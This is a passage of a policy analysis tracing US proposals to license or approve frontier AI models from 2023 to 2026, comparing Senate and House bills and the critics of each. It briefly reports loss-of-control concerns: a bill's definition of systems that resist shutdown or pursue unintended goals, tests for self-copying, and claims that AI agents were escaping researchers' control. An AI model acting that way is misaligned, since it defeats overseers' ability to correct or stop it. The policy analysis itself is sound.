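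Hawley did not want any child to be a "guinea pig" for faults that Microsoft would fix afterward. Smith said that he was not asking for trust, and that this was why there should be a licensing obligation. Hawley reminded him that no such obligation existed.

Smith had a fair point about the limited release, which exposed the fault while few people were using the product. It is less clear that a license would have helped, because an examiner would have had to anticipate a two-hour conversation that Microsoft's own staff had not. Hawley's age limit would have worked without anybody predicting what the chatbot might say, provided that Microsoft could enforce it. But it would also have kept the algebra tutor from the eighth grader, and the bright-line rules that Hartzog favored usually block some useful applications in this way.

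### Is licensing a half measure?

Smith told Blumenthal that licensing was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but would not be sufficient for every issue. This closely matches the first part of Hartzog's definition of a half measure. Hartzog praised licensing, but he also listed certifications, audits and assessments as typical half measures, and a license usually depends on all three.

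Whether licensing is a half measure depends on what a company must do to get the license. If it only has to keep a testing program and report its accidents, which is all that the senators' one-page outline clearly required, then the license is a half measure. The company goes on making money as before and can now tell the public that the government has approved it. Hartzog warned that industry turns procedural checks into this sort of box-checking. But if a regulator can refuse the license, the company's incentives change, because it earns nothing from a model until it has persuaded the regulator to approve it.

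Even a strict license addresses only the dangers that the regulator examines. A company might prove that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon and then use the same model to sell people things they do not need. Hartzog therefore wanted licensing combined with substantive duties and strong liability. At the hearing, he praised the framework because it used many tools.

### Hartzog's later work

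*Against AI Half Measures*, a 2025 draft by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, expands the testimony and partly answers Hirono's objection. It distinguishes half measures that are "foundational and stackable", such as transparency and bias mitigation, which lawmakers can build on, from those that are simply ineffective, such as a company's own code of ethics. It also adds privacy-enhancing technologies and AI study committees to the list of half measures. The technologies let companies use data while exposing less of it, but they do not help if the system's purpose is harmful. Hartzog and his colleagues write that most of the committees lead to no legislation.

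They are more cautious about licensing than its place in the testimony suggests. They repeat Hartzog's praise of it almost word for word, but a footnote to their call for testing AI systems before release says this is "not necessarily an endorsement of an AI license system". They see a possible role for a new agency that coordinates others, but note that lawmakers could simply give existing regulators more money now.

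Like Dally, who trusted people to keep control of AI, Hartzog and his colleagues play down the risk of losing it, but they distrust the people who have that control. They call the question of AI-driven extinction a "red herring" that draws attention from whether particular systems, such as face surveillance, should exist. If AI does cause harm on that scale, they expect industry to drive it, with governments complicit or inattentive. They are right to hold industry responsible, since companies choose to build and connect the systems. But that does not show that the danger is imaginary, and METR's reviewers could not confidently rule it out. Lawsuits would be of little use after a catastrophe of that size, so anyone who takes the danger seriously has a stronger reason to want approval in advance.

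In other work, Hartzog has moved further from the idea that good testing could make AI acceptable. *Two AI Truths and a Lie* predicts that industry will take everything it can to develop AI and that people will get used to it, but rejects as a lie the claim that this will be for their benefit. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) considers the rule of law, universities and the free press, which depend on people cooperating, taking intellectual risks and holding one another to account. According to Hendrix's summary in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (2026), Hartzog and Silbey find the design of AI systems, from language models to automated decision tools, fundamentally incompatible with such institutions, and not necessarily because anyone misuses them. If they are right, a model could pass every test that Smith proposed and still damage these institutions,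 and it is hard to think of a license condition that would prevent this.

netwars' *Soap dispensers and Skynet*, a blog post on a discussion among privacy scholars, took up the case against half measures with approval. The opposite view appears in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article that makes a case for legal restraint. Its target is the habit of answering each new technological threat with a new statute, and it cites a list of more than 150 federal bills on AI from a single Congress. This objection applies to Hartzog's bans, which name particular technologies. It has less force against his duties of loyalty and care, which are old and general, and he and his coauthors make much of how well consumer protection law has adapted since 1914. But a general duty leaves companies guessing until a court rules. The coauthors would therefore add specific rules for the riskiest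 situations, and those rules would need revising as the technology changed.

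## What became of the licensing proposal, 2023 to 2026

Congress did not enact the licensing plan that the three witnesses discussed. For more than two years, the proposals that made progress focused mainly on having companies disclose what they were doing. After several AI incidents in 2026 changed opinion in Washington, a senator introduced a bill that December that would forbid releasing an advanced model without federal approval.

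### Supporters' reasons and conditions

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, gave the framework one of its warmest receptions. The group's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) argues for licensing because leading developers could not predict when their models would gain new skills, some of which might help an amateur cause a pandemic. The group therefore thought precautions had to be mandatory. It expected catastrophic risks within three to ten years.

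The group also tried to fill gaps in the senators' one-page proposal. It wanted specific thresholds, which the regulator would adjust as developers learned to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. Examiners would check whether a model could write malware, design biological weapons or copy itself. They would also ask which parts of the model the developer planned to share and with whom, so any plan to publish the parameters would come up in the application.

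To limit the burden, the regulator proposed by the Center for AI Policy would quickly approve models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection and autonomous transportation. Dally would have put self-driving vehicles near the top of his list, but the center wanted licenses mainly to prevent disasters, and self-driving accidents kill a few people at a time.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, was more tentative. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new organization "to license AI software". CSET added that lawmakers would first have to define the harms they wanted companies to prevent, and offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point. Such a database would help an examiner recognize familiar faults but would be less useful against a new kind of disaster.

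### Would licensing entrench the large companies?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing in a June 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They expected the falling cost of training to put capable models within reach of people who would never apply for a license. They also thought that concentrating AI in a few companies would create other risks. Guha and colleagues had also warned of such concentration.

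Licensing most threatened the makers of open-weight models, because they could hardly promise to know their customers. A regulator might have good reason to refuse them a license, but refusing would also protect the large companies from a free competitor.

Smith himself had said that a system open to only a few companies would be a step backward. Supporters have since suggested ways to avoid this. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, would cover only developers that spend heavily on AI research. According to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, this lets smaller innovators build new technologies "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". A spending threshold protects small firms, but it would not cover the academic in Smith's virus example.

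Nobody can test the critics' prediction yet, because Congress has not created a license for AI models. If it does, the agency's decisions will be the best evidence of capture. If the agency took longer to approve small developers than large ones, or refused them more often, even though their models did equally well in the same tests, that would be hard to explain innocently. It would also be suspicious if examiners adopted one company's internal tests as the national standard, or if the agency never refused a large applicant even when its own staff had found serious faults.

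Concentration alone would be much weaker evidence, because the field was already concentrated without a licensing law. The Institute for Security and Technology put the number of frontier labs at roughly five in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Could a regulator run it?

The institute took the feasibility objection more seriously. Its comments addressed a blueprint that would require developers to pass through a federal gate run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center. It wrote that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The center would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

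Lawmakers have to decide what happens when a shortage of examiners slows reviews. If the law forbids release until the examiners finish, a shortage delays every model, including the safe ones. If companies can go ahead once a deadline has passed, unsafe models could be released before examiners finish reviewing them.

The job is easier with few applicants, and Smith had expected few. The institute thought that with about five labs to examine, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. This fairly answers the claim that no agency could cope, but only while the threshold stays high. It also doesn't solve Amodei's problem of finding a model's worst behavior before release.

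### The Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, but no law followed. According to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in the two years to January 2025, and none became law.

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal made another attempt with a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The developer would have to join an evaluation program at the Department of Energy and hand over any material needed for it, which might include the model's code, training data and parameters. Nobody could release or sell access to a covered model without meeting both requirements. Breaking this rule would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

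The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before release. Officials would test the model, try to break its safeguards and give the developer a formal report. Even if the report were terrible, a developer that had cooperated could release the model the next day without breaking the law. The ban on deployment still makes the bill look like a licensing law, and Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described it that way, reporting that a model would have to meet the bill's "required safety criteria" before consumers could use it.

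The Energy Secretary might still have some informal power. A developer that refuses a request for material may not deploy its system, so the Secretary could delay a release by asking for more material. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, concluded that the bill gave the department no power of regulatory oversight but amounted to "a de facto regulatory scheme". That seems right, though a company with good lawyers could probably challenge requests made only to delay a release.

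The bill is in some ways more exact than the 2023 framework. It sets a numerical threshold and a penalty, and it defines deployment to include the release of an open-source model, which the framework did not mention. The duty to cooperate can begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run, but the ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally without violating the ban.

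The senators had retreated in other ways. The bill dropped the independent licensing body, the rules on facial recognition, and the right of injured people to sue. It kept licensing only as an option for the Secretary to consider in a plan due within 360 days, which would also recommend standards and certification procedures. The senators wanted Congress to gather evidence before regulating, which partly answers the critics who said nobody knew how to test these models. However, the blog noted that the bill provided no new money for the tests, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

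The threshold would also be hard to update. The Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if a congressional resolution approving it became law. The Center for AI Policy had wanted the regulator to make such changes itself because training methods improve quickly.

The bill's list of incidents to look for begins with loss of control, which Dally had called science fiction. The definition covers a system that resists shutdown or pursues goals its designers did not intend. It also covers any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers", which would include many ordinary bugs.

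Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, senators were saying that none of the pending AI bills was advancing, including a safety bill from Hawley.

### What the companies said later

Altman had proposed a licensing agency in May 2023, but on May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead. He was objecting to prior approval itself, which seems essential to any license. He might have meant only that it was too early, since his original proposal was aimed at future models.

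Smith testified at the same hearing and talked mostly about infrastructure, skills and getting other countries to adopt American technology. His priorities had clearly changed, but this is weaker evidence of a shift on licensing than Altman's answer, because a person can want more exports and still want licenses.

Many policymakers came to favor a milder rule than licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls OpenAI's open support for licensing but finds an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which are their own plans for managing the dangers of their models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such laws may require a company to explain its precautions, but not to wait for a regulator to approve them.

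In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

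This episode suggests that critics in 2023 feared only one kind of capture, in which large companies would ask for strict licenses to keep rivals out. If Hashim is right about the draft, a large company may gain more from a mild federal law that forestalls a strict one. The episode is not itself a case of capture, since no regulator or legislature had adopted the draft.

OpenAI moved partway back toward licensing. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, called for standards to keep people in control of AI, a call also noted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Like a license, this would make progress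 wait for proof of safety. But the limits would come from an agreement among labs, whereas in 2023 Altman had wanted a government agency that could take a license away.

Nvidia's trouble in Congress that week was over chips. Hashim and colleagues report that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had been unaware that Nvidia chips were being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Members of both parties were not satisfied. The inquiry concerns the problem that Smith's "know your customer" rule was meant to solve.

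### How licensing came back in 2026

The debate changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift afterward, especially among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks for months. The president signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft law, as Roll Call reported.

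The administration soon went beyond voluntary reviews. According to Representative Ted Lieu's office, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. The government could stop a model without a licensing statute, but an export law is a poor substitute because it is meant to control what foreigners can get, and a model can do plenty of harm at home. Lieu responded with a bill to require a kill switch, similar to the safety brake Smith had proposed for critical infrastructure.

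Much of the argument in Congress was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have overridden such state laws for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal plan for frontier AI yet proposed, but concluded that, as written, it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026). It defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This part of the bill would not help someone whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a loan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that state laws would lose their force at once, while the private market of assessors meant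 to replace them would take years to set up. It also complained that developers would still decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat.

Over the summer, more incidents and whistleblower reports increased the pressure. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders demanding binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were already considering a power to block unsafe models, together with a duty of care for AI companies. Hartzog had asked for such a duty in 2023, but the negotiators' draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

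In September, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress should act because researchers were losing control of AI agents that worked together. He called this "science fiction come to life". He supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require it.

### The three bills of December 2026

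Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Each of the three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

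They differ on what must happen before a release. The table compares them with the earlier proposals, using the bill texts for the older ones and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues for the December ones.

| Proposal | What a developer must do before release | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Get a license, with programs for testing and risk management | Not specified |
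| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Join a federal testing program and hand over material | Only if the developer does not cooperate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised 2026 | Undergo independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act, 2026 | Undergo independent evaluation and get federal approval | Yes, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act, 2026 draft | Undergo government testing and meet government standards | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary |

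MONITOR is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. They add that it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. It is also the closest to Smith's 2023 proposal, since a developer would have to wait for approval. Under a power to block, a release goes ahead unless an official steps in. The difference matters most when the agency is short of staff or the evidence is unclear. If the agency is in doubt, a licensing requirement keeps the model off the market, while a blocking power requires an official to be confident enough to act, probably against a company with a great deal of money at stake.

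The revised FRONTIER Act therefore provides for models to be evaluated and lets the government block one in an emergency. That is still a considerable change from July, when ARI complained that the developer made the final decision. But without binding standards, a company would struggle to know in advance what might lead the government to block its model.

The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify. Government evaluators inside the companies would test a model before the company used it, even internally, which would close the gap left by the 2025 bill. The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it. Developers would be legally required to pass these steps before using a model, even if nobody issued a document called a license. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills.

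It also goes further than licensing. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, in line with Hartzog's call for strong liability. CAISI could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", whereas Dally had trusted people to keep a human in the loop without a requirement. CAISI could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, which none of the three witnesses had proposed.

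Maloy, a Utah Republican, gives the bill some bipartisan support. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy as saying that companies should have to "show they've done their homework" before wide release. The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the pre-release requirement would not take effect until the second half of 2028.

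The White House has set an earlier deadline of December 31, 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors of all three bills would have to reintroduce them, as would Hawley and Blumenthal with their 2025 bill.
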